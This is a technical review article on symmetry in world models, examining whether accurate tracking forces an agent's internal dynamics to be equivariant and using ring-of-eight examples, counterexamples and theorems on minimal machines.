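# Symmetry in learned world models: whether accurate tracking requires it, and what it does for agents' generalisation

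## What it means for a world model to have a symmetry

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts how its environment will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. Engineers train world models for robots and game-playing programs so that they can test a plan before carrying it out, and neuroscientists look for something similar in animals and people. A symmetry of an environment is a transformation that leaves its rules unchanged. For example, a ball rolls across a level table the same way whichever direction the table faces, so rotating the whole scene is a symmetry. For about a decade, machine-learning researchers have built known symmetries into neural networks and have also tested whether networks learn them without this help. Much of that work concerns whether a model must share an environment's symmetry to predict it well, and what the model gains from sharing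 it.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a world model. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, reports that some use the term for a system that generates video, while others insist that the predictions depend on the agent's actions and prefer predicting compressed internal states to predicting raw images. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines a world model by its function, which is to predict how the task-relevant aspects of the environment may evolve, given a history of interaction and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. This functional definition suits questions about symmetry because it covers a table of numbers as well as a neural network.

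*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) describes a version of a common two-part design. An encoder turns each observation into a code (a short list of numbers), and a forward model predicts the next code from the current code and the action. Tracking means keeping an internal estimate, here the code, in step with what the environment does. In this design, perfect tracking means that encoding the observation that follows an action gives the same code as applying the forward model to the previous code and that action.

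### A ring of eight positions

An agent stands on one of eight positions arranged in a circle and numbered 0 to 7. At each moment it steps left (minus one) or right (plus one), and a right step from 7 leads back to 0. The agent is told its starting position but receives no observations after that, so it has to track its position by counting its steps. If it starts at 6 and steps right three times, its estimate should be 1. Since no later observation can correct a mistake, one wrong prediction can make every later estimate wrong.

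The rule T gives the next state from the current state s (here, the position) and the action a. On the ring, T(s, a) = s + a, where a is +1 or −1 and the sum wraps around at 8. Eight positions and two actions give 16 transitions, which fully specify the dynamics.

Now rotate everything by k places. The agent that stood at s stands at s + k, and a right step is still a right step. Its next position is s + k + a, which is the old next position moved along by k. There are eight such rotations, counting the one by zero places. A reflection sends s to k − s and also swaps left and right, so the action changes sign; the next position is k − s − a, which is the mirror image of s + a. There are eight of these too. One equation covers all 16 cases:

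T(g·s, g·a) = g·T(s, a)

Here g is a transformation, and g·s is the result of applying it to s. Transforming the situation and then letting the environment run gives the same result as letting it run and transforming afterwards. Park, Biza and colleagues (2022) use this equation to define a symmetric transition rule in *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models*. In one of their examples, blocks sit on a grid, and a quarter turn moves the blocks and also turns the action "up" into "left". Forgetting to transform the action is an easy mistake, and on the ring it would wrongly rule out all the reflections.

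The 16 transformations form a group, which is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. For example, rotating by 3 places and then by 6 is the same as rotating by 1, and two reflections in a row make a rotation. Every transformation of the ring can be undone, but some environments include irreversible actions. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2025), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, point out that such actions don't fit into group theory, so they extend the framework to other algebras.

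The orbit of a situation is the set of situations produced by applying each transformation in the group to it. Under rotations alone, the ring's 16 transitions fall into two orbits, the eight right steps and the eight left steps. Adding reflections merges these into a single orbit, because a reflection turns right steps into left steps.

Orbits explain why a learner that assumes a symmetry might need to see fewer transitions. Suppose training keeps the agent on positions 0 to 4. It steps right from 0, 1, 2 and 3, and left from 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it sees 8 of the 16 transitions. A lookup table that stores every transition separately has no entries for the other eight, so any prediction it gives at position 6 is a guess. A learner that assumes rotation symmetry needs to see only one right step and one left step. Once it has seen that a right step leads from 2 to 3, it can fill in the other seven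 right steps by rotation. If it also assumes reflection symmetry, a single step in either direction determines all 16 transitions.

The lookup table is an extreme case of a symmetry-blind learner, which has to learn any symmetry from its training data. Dean and colleagues list the usual ways to help a learner by making it symmetry-aware: through the architecture, the training objective, or data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples. How much this helps plausibly depends on orbit coverage, the share of an orbit that appears in the training data. In this example, orbit coverage is one half.

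This saving relies on an assumption that may be false. If there is a wall between positions 5 and 6, an agent that stays on positions 0 to 4 has exactly the same experiences as it would without the wall. A learner that assumes rotation symmetry still extends what it learned there to the whole ring, so its predictions at the wall are wrong.

The terminology can be confusing because the agent's own steps can form a group too. *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2026) treats each action as a transformation of the state, and on the ring a right step is a rotation by one place. Ivashkov and colleagues likewise use "equivariance" for an encoder that respects the agent's actions, which is the same as the consistency condition for tracking. The symmetry equation above instead compares a whole situation with its transformed copy. The ring's reflections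 satisfy it, though no sequence of steps amounts to a reflection.

### Dynamics, observations, task and data

Everything so far concerned the dynamics. The agent's observations, its task and its training data have symmetries of their own, which need not match.

Dean and colleagues describe a chain in which the state of the world produces an observation, from which an inference process produces the agent's internal state. A symmetry can be lost at the first step, when the state produces the observation. Suppose the ring agent has a sensor that reads "light" at position 3, where there is a lamp, and "dark" everywhere else. Stepping works as before, but rotation by one place no longer corresponds to any transformation of the sensor readings, because it carries the dark position 2 to the light position 3 and the dark position 4 to the dark position 5. Of the 16 transformations, only doing nothing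 and the reflection that keeps position 3 in place leave the readings unchanged.

Camera images pose a different difficulty. When a car turns, the pixels in a photograph of it change in a definite way, but Park and colleagues note that this change is hard to write down, unlike the rotation of a flat picture of a digit. This is a practical obstacle to symmetry-aware design because, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) explains, an equivariant network generally requires its designer to know in advance both the group and how it acts on the inputs.

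Tasks often break a symmetry that the dynamics have. Putting food at position 5, for example, makes that position special without changing any transitions. In *Exploiting Symmetry in Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Asymmetric Rewards*, Sonmez, Junnarkar and Arcak (2024) work with two cars that have to reach assigned parking spots. Each car handles the same way whatever its position and heading, but the reward depends on where the spots are. A model of the cars can therefore use the full symmetry, even though a policy for parking them can't simply do the same.

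Only two of the ring's 16 transformations preserve the set of eight transitions in the data from positions 0 to 4: doing nothing and the reflection that swaps 0 with 4. If the agent spends more time near 0 than near 4, even the reflection fails to preserve the transitions' frequencies. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model of the environment, which must cover every possible sequence of actions, from a model restricted to the interactions that actually occur. The restricted model can be far simpler. In their example of a noisy environment with two hidden states, it needs finitely many internal states, while the unrestricted model needs infinitely many. For the agent that never leaves positions 0 to 4, the restricted model is a corridor of five positions rather than a ring, yet it accounts perfectly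 for everything the agent has met. We therefore need to specify the range of interactions over which a model is accurate before asking what its accuracy implies.

### Where in the model a symmetry can sit

Symmetry is most visible in the model's predictions. A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way, and invariant if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged. On the ring, the predicted next position should be equivariant, while the predicted distance from the old position to the new one should be invariant. The equivariance error is the distance between the model's output for a transformed input and the transformed version of its original output. This is easy to compute for predictions because we know how positions on a ring rotate.

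A model that predicts all 16 transitions correctly must make symmetric predictions, because the true transition rule is symmetric. But a model can make symmetric predictions without being accurate. For example, a model that predicts the agent never moves has an equivariance error of zero, even though it gets every transition wrong.

A model's internal states can also have a symmetry. Suppose the model's code for position s is a point on a circle in the plane, at an angle of 45 degrees times s. Rotating the ring by one place then turns every code by 45 degrees. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) separately states the two conditions such a model must meet. The encoder must map transformed observations to correspondingly transformed codes, and the predictor must map transformed codes and actions to correspondingly transformed next codes. Testing either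 condition is a problem in a network that nobody designed this way, as Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) emphasise in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, because no one has specified what "correspondingly transformed" means for its hidden layers.

Finally, a symmetry can be in the equations or weights from which the model computes its predictions. The rule "next position = current position + a number for each action" doesn't depend on where the agent is, and it stays rotation-symmetric whatever the two numbers are. A lookup table with 16 correct entries makes identical predictions, but changing any one entry breaks the symmetry. Park and colleagues give an example of how this difference can appear in trained networks. They trained two small networks to mark the peaks of 10,000 randomly shifted sine waves. Both networks began with an unconstrained layer, but one then used convolutions,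 which treat every time point alike, while the other used more unconstrained layers. After training, each column of weights in the first layer of the network with convolutions was roughly a shifted copy of its neighbour, which is the pattern that shift symmetry requires. The first layer of the fully unconstrained network had no such pattern.

### When "the representation is equivariant" is an empty claim

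Claims about a model's internal states need more care than claims about its predictions, because in their weakest form they are true of almost any model. Suppose the encoder E is one-to-one, so that no two states share a code. For any transformation g of the states, the map E∘g∘E⁻¹ decodes a code, applies g, and encodes the result. With this map acting on the codes, the equivariance condition holds exactly, even if the encoder has nothing to do with the symmetry.

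Suppose a model encodes positions 0 to 7 on the ring as the arbitrary numbers 3, 0, 6, 5, 1, 7, 2, 4. Rotation by one place then sends code 3 to 0, 0 to 6, 6 to 5 and so on. This is a valid transformation of the codes, and it composes and undoes as rotations should. If the model also tracks perfectly, its internal update rule has the symmetry too, because each internal step is the real step written in the codes. But writing the transformation down requires listing eight separate cases, which is no shorter than describing the ring from scratch.

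Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, saw this and concluded that the structure of the map on codes matters, not its existence. They asked that the map be simple, for example linear, and that the same map work for every image. Shakerinava, Mondal and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Transformation Coding*, later proved the general result, under the heading "Equivariance is Cheap, Actions Matter", that any one-to-one code is equivariant to any group of transformations.

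With the extra requirement, the claim can fail, so it is worth testing. Lenc and Vedaldi tested it on AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. Rotating the input images by 90 degrees raised its error rate from 43% to 75%. They then inserted a linear map after one of the layers, trained it to compensate for the rotation, and measured the error on held-out images. A map after the first layer reduced the error to 44%, but one after the fifth reduced it only to 53%, so a linear map captured the rotation's effect less well on the deeper codes. Flipping the images left to right raised the error only to 44% without any map, so the network was already invariant to flips, or close to it.

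Schlesinger and colleagues showed that a symmetry can exist in a model's outputs without being simple. They ran all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels through a filter that respects quarter turns, then relabelled the outputs at random without merging any. The scrambled outputs scored perfectly on a test that checks only whether the outputs for original and rotated images determine one another. They scored close to chance on a second test, which compares the geometry of the two sets of outputs. Both scores are correct because the tests measure different properties.

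Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, gives the exact condition for encoders that discard information: states that share a code must still share a code after the transformation. An encoder that keeps only whether the ring position is odd or even passes, because rotation by one place swaps the two codes. An encoder that merges positions 0 and 1 and keeps the rest apart fails, because rotation moves that pair to positions 1 and 2, which have different codes. The bare condition therefore rules out some lossy encoders, and real networks satisfy it only in part. Sun took pairs of inputs for which pretrained vision networks gave nearly identical outputs and shifted the hue of both inputs by the same amount. Across four networks, between 25% and 46% of the pairs still matched afterwards, compared with 1% for random pairs.

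An encoder that gives every state the same code trivially satisfies the symmetry condition, but it is useless. This failure, called collapse, happens in practice when training rewards only codes that are easy to predict. Ivashkov and colleagues therefore also require faithfulness, which means that an action that changes the observations must change the codes too.

Even random codes can meet the requirement of linearity. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) builds on the fact that if the codes along an orbit are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the transformation automatically acts on them linearly. If each of the ring's eight positions is given a random code of eight numbers, a matrix that shifts every code to the next one almost certainly exists. Eight random points in a plane would almost certainly have no such matrix, though eight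 evenly spaced points on a circle do. The random eight-number codes and the circle differ when the matrix is fitted on only part of the orbit. On the circle, seeing where rotation sends positions 0 and 1 determines the matrix, which then correctly maps the other six. With eight independent codes, a matrix fitted to some of the positions carries no information about the rest. This is a reason to treat the requirement of a single map, tested on inputs not used to fit it, as at least as important as linearity.

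Two questions remain open. The first is whether accurate tracking requires the symmetry. An agent that tracks the ring without error makes symmetric predictions, but it may not have to represent the 16 transformations internally in a form simple enough to be meaningful. *Compositional Symmetry as Compression* (Ruffini, 2025) argues from tracking to symmetry and claims that it does have to. The second question is whether the symmetry helps outside the training data, for example by letting an agent that has only walked between positions 0 and 4 keep count at position 6.

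## The argument that accurate tracking forces symmetry

The most direct case that accurate tracking requires internal symmetry comes from researchers at the Barcelona company Neuroelectrics. In *Structured Dynamics in the Algorithmic Agent*, Ruffini, Castaldo and Vohryzek (2025) conclude that tracking "forces the agent to mirror the symmetry properties of the generative world model". Ruffini restated the argument in *Compositional Symmetry as Compression*, published in workshop proceedings in 2026. Both papers are theoretical, and the claim is intended to cover brains as well as artificial networks. It concerns the equations by which the agent's internal state changes, and the weights in those equations, so it is much stronger than the claim that an accurate model makes symmetric predictions.

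Both papers belong to a research programme called Kolmogorov Theory, which treats an agent as a program that compresses its sensory data. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. On this view, finding a short program for the data amounts to having a model of the world. The derivation does not use compression, but compression becomes important once problems with the derivation arise.

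### A stream of images moved by a group

In the main example, an agent watches a moving hand. Ruffini and colleagues estimate that the image on the retina has about a million pixels, while the hand's posture can be described with about a hundred numbers, one for each ligament or tendon. Hand images therefore make up only a small part of the space of possible images. They describe this part using one reference image I₀ and a group of transformations, so that every other hand image is γ·I₀ for some transformation γ. As the hand moves, the agent receives the stream I(t) = γ(t)·I₀.

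This group is continuous, unlike the 16 transformations of the ring, so it includes arbitrarily small changes, and repeating small changes produces large ones. Turning a picture by one degree 90 times turns it by 90 degrees. Each independent direction of small change is called a generator. Rotations of a plane have one generator, and rotations in three dimensions have three. A function that respects all the generators also respects every transformation that small steps can reach. A jointed body adds at least one generator per joint. The position of a robot cat's claw comes from applying the joints' movements in a fixed order.

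Real bodies complicate this because a finger bends only so far. "Bend by ten degrees" makes sense for an open hand but not for a clenched fist. The argument therefore uses a pseudogroup, in which each transformation may apply to only part of the space, and two transformations combine wherever the result makes sense. Similarly, in the corridor of positions 0 to 4, "shift one place to the right" applies at positions 0 to 3 but not at position 4.

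### What the argument establishes for feedforward networks

Ruffini and colleagues begin with feedforward networks, which pass an image through a fixed series of layers. When a small transformation alters the image, each layer multiplies the resulting change by its weights and by the slopes of its activation functions, so the chain rule gives the change at any depth. If the network classifies images as "cat" or "not cat", turning the cat slightly must not alter the answer, so the change has to vanish before the output. If the network is an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input, the output has to change by the same amount as the input. In both cases, each generator of the transformations yields equations that the weights must satisfy.

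These equations are correct, but they restrict the combined effect of the layers and leave the individual layers fairly free. For example, suppose an autoencoder has two linear layers, where the first multiplies the image by an invertible matrix A and the second multiplies the result by the inverse of A. Whichever invertible matrix A is, the autoencoder reproduces every image perfectly, so it satisfies the autoencoder condition for every group of transformations.

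The rest of the argument also relies on the hidden activity depending only on the current image, which is true of a feedforward network but not of every network. Because of this, rotating the image determines the new pattern of activity in each layer, and as long as different images produce different patterns, the group automatically acts on the hidden layers. In a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself, the hidden activity also depends on what came before. Two agents looking at the same image can therefore be in different hidden states, and rotating the image doesn't determine how either state should change.

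### The step from the readout to the whole agent

The agent in both papers is a recurrent network in continuous time. Write x for the full list of its internal variables, ẋ for their rates of change, w for its weights, and p for an operation that picks out the variables serving as the readout. Tracking means that two statements hold together:

ẋ = F(x; w, I(t))

p(x) ≈ I(t)

The second statement would fail for arbitrary weights, because the first already determines what the readout does. The argument assumes that some training process has found weights for which both statements hold. The question is then what else must be true.

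They first hold the hand still. The readout must then stay at I, so its variables don't change, and the agent's activity stays within the set of states that have those readout values. Next they use the fact that the same weights have to work for every posture of the hand. If an internal state x goes with the image I, they reason, then a transformed state γ·x should go with the transformed image γ·I. This gives the equivariance condition:

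F(γ·x; w, γ·I) = γ·F(x; w, I) and p(γ·x) = γ·p(x)

This equation has the same form as the equation for the ring, with the agent's state in place of the world's state and the image in place of the action. If it holds, some weights must be equal and others must be zero, much as in a convolutional network, and each generator adds its own restrictions.

The whole argument depends on the justification for this condition. The 2025 paper introduces it as an assumption ("We assume the system is symmetric"), then describes it as "simply a consequence" of tracking and of how the images are generated, because the agent can by definition track any version of the hand. In the later paper, Ruffini no longer presents it as an assumption and writes that effective tracking "demands that the internal dynamics respect the same action".

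But the ability to track every version of the hand directly constrains only the readout, p(x), and not the agent's other variables. The argument also requires γ·x to be defined, and tracking alone doesn't define it. A rule for rotating images doesn't specify how to change the membrane potential of a neuron three synapses away from the retina.

### The parallel with Noether's theorem

The argument supports this step with an analogy from physics. Noether's theorem links continuous symmetries to quantities that stay constant. For example, the laws governing a planet's motion around its star are the same in every direction, so the planet's angular momentum is constant.

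Ruffini and colleagues construct something similar for an agent. If a group carries solutions of the agent's equations to other solutions, they can choose one solution as a reference and label each of the others with the transformation that carries the reference to it. Distinct trajectories never cross, so every state belongs to a single trajectory, and that trajectory's label is the conserved quantity because it stays the same as the state moves along.

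Their toy system has two variables obeying ẋ = 0 and ẏ = 1. Shifting x turns one solution into another, and the value of x serves as the label. The constraint x = C can hold for any C if x starts at C, but y = C can hold only for an instant because y keeps growing. They conclude that an agent can track a still image only if its readout depends on conserved labels.

This parallels Noether's theorem but isn't an application of it. The theorem applies to systems governed by a variational principle, meaning that the path a system actually takes makes some overall quantity stationary. *Dynamical symmetries in the fluctuation-driven regime* (Vastola, 2026) points out that most systems of interest in neuroscience and artificial intelligence can't be described by any such principle. The labelling construction doesn't need one, because it requires only that trajectories don't cross.

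It has two other weaknesses. First, the construction derives a conserved quantity from a symmetry, whereas the tracking argument derives a symmetry, specifically the symmetry of hands, from a conserved readout. Second, according to the paper, a system of N equations has N − 1 conserved quantities, at least locally, whatever world it is in. Finding conserved quantities in an agent is therefore no evidence that its equations share the world's symmetry.

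The other weakness is that the readout isn't constant when an agent corrects its errors, since it moves from a wrong value towards the right one. If all the agent's trajectories for a given image end at the same point, any continuous quantity that is constant along every trajectory must have the same value everywhere, so it can't label anything. The argument also covers tracking that becomes accurate only after a delay, but "conserved" then means only that the readout stays constant once it has settled, which follows directly from tracking, without any symmetry.

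The claim about a smaller space also holds without symmetry. If the agent has X variables and the image fixes Y of them, the rest can vary in at most X − Y dimensions. If the image drifts slowly through M parameters, Ruffini's bound allows at most M more. This bound is correct but loose, because with the 2025 paper's figures of a million pixels and 16 billion cortical neurons, fixing the readout removes less than 0.01% of the dimensions. The same paper suggests that brain recordings might compress to about as many dimensions as the world's generative model has, or about a hundred for the hand. That would require almost all the other neurons to settle at values determined by the image too, which tracking doesn't guarantee.

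Both papers extend the picture to a hierarchy of levels. In the 2025 paper, "it's a cat" restricts the agent's state to one region, and "it's white with blue eyes" restricts it to a smaller region inside the first. The later paper uses the controls of an animated cat, which run from the camera through the body, spine and limbs to the face, fur and lighting. Each level of the agent handles its own transformations. The most detailed level predicts first, corrects its prediction as far as its own transformations allow, and sends a blurred version of the remaining error to the next level up. Ruffini calls this account of prediction tentative. The hierarchy doesn't strengthen the central argument, because it still assumes the point in question, that each level's transformations act on the agent's internal state.

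### A tracker with a spare variable

A small example shows that tracking can succeed while the equivariance condition fails. Let the image be a point in the plane, I = (I₁, I₂), and let the group be the rotations about the origin. The agent has a readout y = (y₁, y₂) and one spare variable h:

ẏ = −2(y − I)

ḣ = −h + I₁

y approaches a still image exponentially and follows a slowly moving one with a small lag. For example, if the image circles the origin at 0.1 radians per unit of time, the lag settles at about 5% of the circle's radius. The spare variable drifts towards I₁ and affects nothing else.

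This agent meets the later paper's standard for tracking. Ruffini defines the error E as y − I and V as ½|E|², and requires that V̇ ≤ −α|E|² + β|İ|² for some positive α and β. The agent satisfies this inequality with α = 1 and β = 1/4.

Now suppose that some smooth action of the rotations on (y, h) does make the equations equivariant. As the image turns, this action must change h at some rate per radian, which we can call c(y, h). Turning the image changes I₁ at the rate −I₂. Since the rotated copy of every solution has to be a solution too, the equation for h requires

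dc/dt = −c − I₂

Write c₁, c₂ and c_h for the slopes of c with respect to y₁, y₂ and h. By the chain rule, the requirement becomes

−2(y₁ − I₁)c₁ − 2(y₂ − I₂)c₂ + (I₁ − h)c_h = −c − I₂

This has to hold for every state and every image, so we can match coefficients. I₂ has the coefficient 2c₂ on the left and −1 on the right, so c₂ = −1/2 everywhere. So c is −y₂/2 plus a term that doesn't depend on y₂. The terms containing y₂ alone must also match. The left side has −2y₂c₂, which is y₂, while the −c on the right side contributes y₂/2. These can't be equal for every y₂, so no such c exists. We never assumed that the action was linear, so the proof also rules out curved actions.

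The conflict arises because y and h settle at different speeds. If h obeyed ḣ = −2(h − I₁) instead, the speeds would match and c = −y₂ would work. Any other positive settling rate for h gives the same contradiction, so the example doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers, and an agent of this kind is equivariant only if the two speeds match.

The symmetry holds again once the agent has settled. Settled states satisfy y = I and h = I₁, so they form a one-to-one code for images. Such a state can be rotated by rotating y and setting h to the new value of y₁. Any one-to-one code allows a relabelling like this, but it covers only the settled states, and the equivariance condition applies to all states, including those the agent passes through while correcting an error.

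If the definition also let the transformation of the internal state depend on the current image, the claim would be nearly empty, because a suitable shift of the state works for any stable linear tracker and any transformation of the images. For the rotation, we could shift h by however much the rotation changes I₁, and the equation for h would keep its form as long as the image is still.

### Would an agent that compresses drop the spare variable?

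The best reply is that h is unnecessary, because deleting its equation leaves an agent that tracks just as well and is equivariant under rotations. Kolmogorov Theory is about agents that use short programs, and an agent under pressure to shorten its program would drop h. Neither derivation includes this premise, but it is consistent with the framework and answers this particular counterexample.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) makes the reply more precise. It treats the world and the regulator as programs, and weights each pair that could have produced an observed output by the length of the pair's shortest joint description. Each extra bit halves a pair's weight, so an idle equation in the agent lowers the weight of its pair. The main theorem applies when switching the regulator on makes the output Δ bits simpler. The larger Δ is, the less weight goes to pairs in which the regulator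 and the world share little information.

However, this theorem doesn't imply equivariance. In it, "the regulator contains a model" means that knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world, and Ruffini says that the regulator need not contain a dynamical copy of the world. Adding the spare variable doesn't reduce the information the agent shares with the world. The only reason to remove it is the initial weighting in favour of short programs. Whether brains or trained networks follow anything like that weighting is an empirical question.

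Even an agent with no spare variables can break the symmetry. Consider

ẏ = −tanh(y − I)

where tanh, a standard activation function that levels off at 1 and −1, acts on each coordinate separately. This agent tracks still and slowly moving images. When its error is (1, 1), it moves at a speed of about 1.08. Rotating that error by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), and the agent then moves at only about 0.89, whereas a rotation-equivariant agent would move equally fast in both cases. Choosing a different action on y can't help. The state y is at rest when the image is also y, so its transformed copy must be at rest under the rotated image, and only the ordinary rotation of y achieves that.

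Compression does not seem to rule this agent out. Its rule is about as short as the symmetric agent's, and could easily be shorter in a language where tanh is the basic operation, as it is in many neural networks. Kolmogorov complexity is defined only up to a constant that depends on the choice of language, and for two one-line rules that constant can be larger than the difference in their lengths.

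Pressure for a short program can also leave redundant states in place, because a short description need not have few states. Take a program that watches a stream of zeros and ones for a particular eight-digit pattern. The simplest version stores the last eight digits and compares them with the pattern, which takes 256 states. The machine with the fewest states needs only nine, one for each number of digits matched so far, but specifying which state to return to after each mismatch can make its description longer.

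A theorem by Shoval, Alon and Sontag derives internal symmetry from symmetric behaviour, but it assumes a minimal system, meaning one with no unreachable states and no two states that behave identically. It also requires the output to respond symmetrically throughout, including while the system is still settling. Accurate tracking of still and slow images does not guarantee either condition, since the agent with the spare variable fails the first and the tanh agent fails the second.

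Independent work gives some support for a link between compression and symmetry, but the symmetry it finds is approximate. In *An Informational Parsimony Perspective on Probabilistic Symmetries*, Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani found that as they compressed simple synthetic systems more strongly, new equivariances appeared but were increasingly inexact. Ruffini and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between short programs and groups is intuitive and still needs a rigorous treatment.

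### Limits and responses

Ruffini also notes that every construction in the later paper is local, and that extending the results to the whole space requires further compatibility conditions. The analysis covers images that are still or change slowly compared with the agent's own dynamics, and it leaves out noise. To keep an error-correcting agent equivariant, Ruffini chooses a feedback term that commutes with every generator. He does not derive this choice from tracking, and the tanh agent shows that agents with other feedback terms can also track. Both papers leave the detailed analysis of the feedback to future work. The later one adds that the approach may fail when the space of possible scenes is very complex.

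Neither paper seems to have received a published reply, but there is a similar dispute about a theorem that the 2025 paper uses to argue that agents contain models at all. In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed that anything able to regulate a system well has to model it. According to the essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, they actually prove that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state and then acts on it. The regulator need not do this internally. Like the repair for symmetry, the essay's repair adds a minimality requirement. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) instead say that the model may lie in an observer's interpretation of the agent. Similarly, an outside observer can always write down a relabelling of the settled states, whether or not the agent's equations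 have the symmetry.

Ruffini also leaves empirical tests to future work, and proposes running them on equivariant architectures, using data with known symmetries. Such tests could show that symmetric agents track well. But to test whether tracking forces symmetry, researchers would need to take networks with no built-in symmetry, train them to track, and check whether their equations become equivariant both on and away from the settled states.

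## What has been proved about behaviour and internal structure

Several theorems connect a system's behaviour to its internal structure, although tracking alone does not force an agent's equations to be symmetric. The theorems differ in what they assume and in what they mean by internal structure. The one that assumes the least concerns only a model's predictions and has a two-line proof.

### Accurate predictions are nearly symmetric

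Let x be a situation together with an action, f the true rule for what happens next, m the model's prediction, and d the distance between two outcomes. Suppose that f is equivariant, that the transformation g preserves distances, and that the model errs by at most ε at both x and g·x. Then

d(m(g·x), g·m(x)) ≤ d(m(g·x), f(g·x)) + d(f(g·x), g·m(x))

= d(m(g·x), f(g·x)) + d(f(x), m(x)) ≤ 2ε

The left side is the equivariance error at x. The first line bounds it using the triangle inequality, with the true value f(g·x) as the intermediate point. The second line replaces f(g·x) with g·f(x) and then removes g from both points, which doesn't change the distance between them.

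No bound smaller than 2ε holds in general. Suppose a model predicts the motion of a ball rolling around a circular track. If the model overshoots by ε at x and undershoots by ε at the rotated copy of x, its equivariance error is exactly 2ε, but if it overshoots by ε at both, the equivariance error is zero. When g stretches distances by a factor of up to L, the same derivation gives a bound of (1 + L)ε.

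The bound applies to a situation x only if someone has checked the model at both x and g·x. For example, the agent that stays on positions 0 to 4 of the ring sees 8 of the 16 transitions. For rotation by one place, only 6 of those 8 have their rotated copies in the data, and for rotation by four places, none do. A lookup table could therefore predict every transition the agent has seen perfectly and still make highly asymmetric predictions about the other half of the ring.

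### The smallest machine that tracks the ring

Results about a tracker's internal states need an assumption about how much redundancy those states contain. We can treat the tracker as a machine with a set of internal states, an update rule F that gives the next state from the current state and the step, and a readout h that gives the position from the state. The machine is minimal if it has no unreachable states and no two states that produce the same readouts after every possible sequence of steps.

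Two minimal machines with the same behaviour are isomorphic, so they differ only in the names of their states. The proof pairs the states that machines A and B reach after the same sequence of steps. If two different sequences end in the same state of A, then A's later readouts are the same after either sequence, so B's must be too. Since B has no two states that behave identically, both sequences end in the same state of B. The same argument works with A and B exchanged, so the pairing is one-to-one, and it includes every state because every state is reachable. No other pairing is an isomorphism, because an isomorphism must pair the starting states, and each step then determines the next pair.

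Now take a minimal machine that tracks the ring perfectly from position 0, and pick one of the 16 transformations, g. Build a comparison machine from the same states. It starts in the state for position g·0, responds to each step a as the original responds to g·a, and undoes g in its readout. Because the ring's dynamics are symmetric, the comparison machine also tracks perfectly from position 0. It is minimal too, so exactly one pairing ρ connects the two machines, and it satisfies

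F(ρ(z), g·a) = ρ(F(z, a)) and h(ρ(z)) = g·h(z)

These are the equivariance conditions for the tracker's internal states. Only one pairing can satisfy those conditions for each transformation. Repeating the construction for all 16 transformations gives an action of the whole group, because applying the pairings for two transformations in turn satisfies the conditions for the combined transformation and so must give its pairing.

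A minimal tracker of the ring has eight states, one per position, and ρ sends the state for s to the state for g·s. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because ρ can be defined this way for any one-to-one code, even one that assigns arbitrary numbers to the positions. Minimality makes the action unique, but not necessarily linear or quick to write down.

If the machine isn't minimal, even this can fail. For example, the machine could have a ninth state, 3′, that also reads "position 3". A right step from 2 leads to state 3, while a left step from 4 leads to state 3′. From either state, a right step leads to 4 and a left step leads to 2. This machine never makes a mistake, and all nine of its states are reachable.

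It has no rotation symmetry, though. Rotation by one place would have to match the two states for position 3 with the single state for position 4. Rotation fails even if it is allowed to merge states. A right step from 1 leads to state 2, so the rotated copy of state 2 must be where a right step from 2 leads, which is 3. But a left step from 3 also leads to state 2, so the rotated copy must also be where a left step from 4 leads, which is 3′. The same conflict rules out every transformation except doing nothing and the reflection that keeps position 3 in place, which swaps states 3 and 3′.

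Minimality is sufficient for the symmetry but not necessary. A machine that stores its last step as well as its position has 16 states in matching pairs, and all 16 transformations act on it. Uneven redundancy breaks the symmetry in the nine-state machine.

Merging states 3 and 3′ restores the symmetric eight-state machine. More generally, removing the unreachable states from any perfect tracker of the ring and merging those that behave identically produces a machine with all 16 symmetries. An observer can therefore always extract a symmetric machine from such a tracker, though the tracker's own internal structure may not be symmetric.

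Exactness matters here as well, because a small error in behaviour doesn't guarantee a small departure from internal symmetry. Suppose the readout for state 3′ is 3.01 instead of 3. No two states now behave identically, so the machine is minimal, and its readout is never wrong by more than 0.01. The rotations still fail for the same reason as before, and the internal codes for 3 and 3′ can be as far apart as we like. This is a serious limitation for trained networks, whose outputs are rarely exact.

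### A theorem for continuous systems

Shoval, Alon and Sontag (2011), in *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems*, prove a similar result for systems governed by differential equations. They had living cells in mind, many of which respond to a change in their surroundings and then return to their usual activity. Such a system has an internal state z, an input u and an output y:

ż = F(z, u), y = h(z)

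The system settles to a single steady state under any constant input. In one experiment, it settles under a background input and then receives a changing input while its output is recorded. A second experiment repeats this with a transformation π applied to both the background and the changing input. The response is invariant if the two recordings agree at every moment, for all inputs and all backgrounds.

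Running every such experiment is impossible, so the theorem replaces them with a condition on the equations. An equivariance family is a set of differentiable maps ρ of the internal states, one for each π, that satisfy

F(ρ(z), πu) = ρ′(z)F(z, u) and h(ρ(z)) = h(z)

where ρ′(z) is the matrix of slopes of ρ. Theorem 1 of the paper states that an analytic and irreducible system responds invariantly if and only if it has an equivariance family.

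"Analytic" means that the functions in the equations can be written as power series near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and logarithms are analytic, as are their ratios when the denominators are never zero. "Irreducible" is the continuous counterpart of "minimal". It requires that no conservation law confine the state to a lower-dimensional subset of the space, and that no two states give the same outputs for every input. The earlier counterexample fails the second condition because its spare variable never affects the readout.
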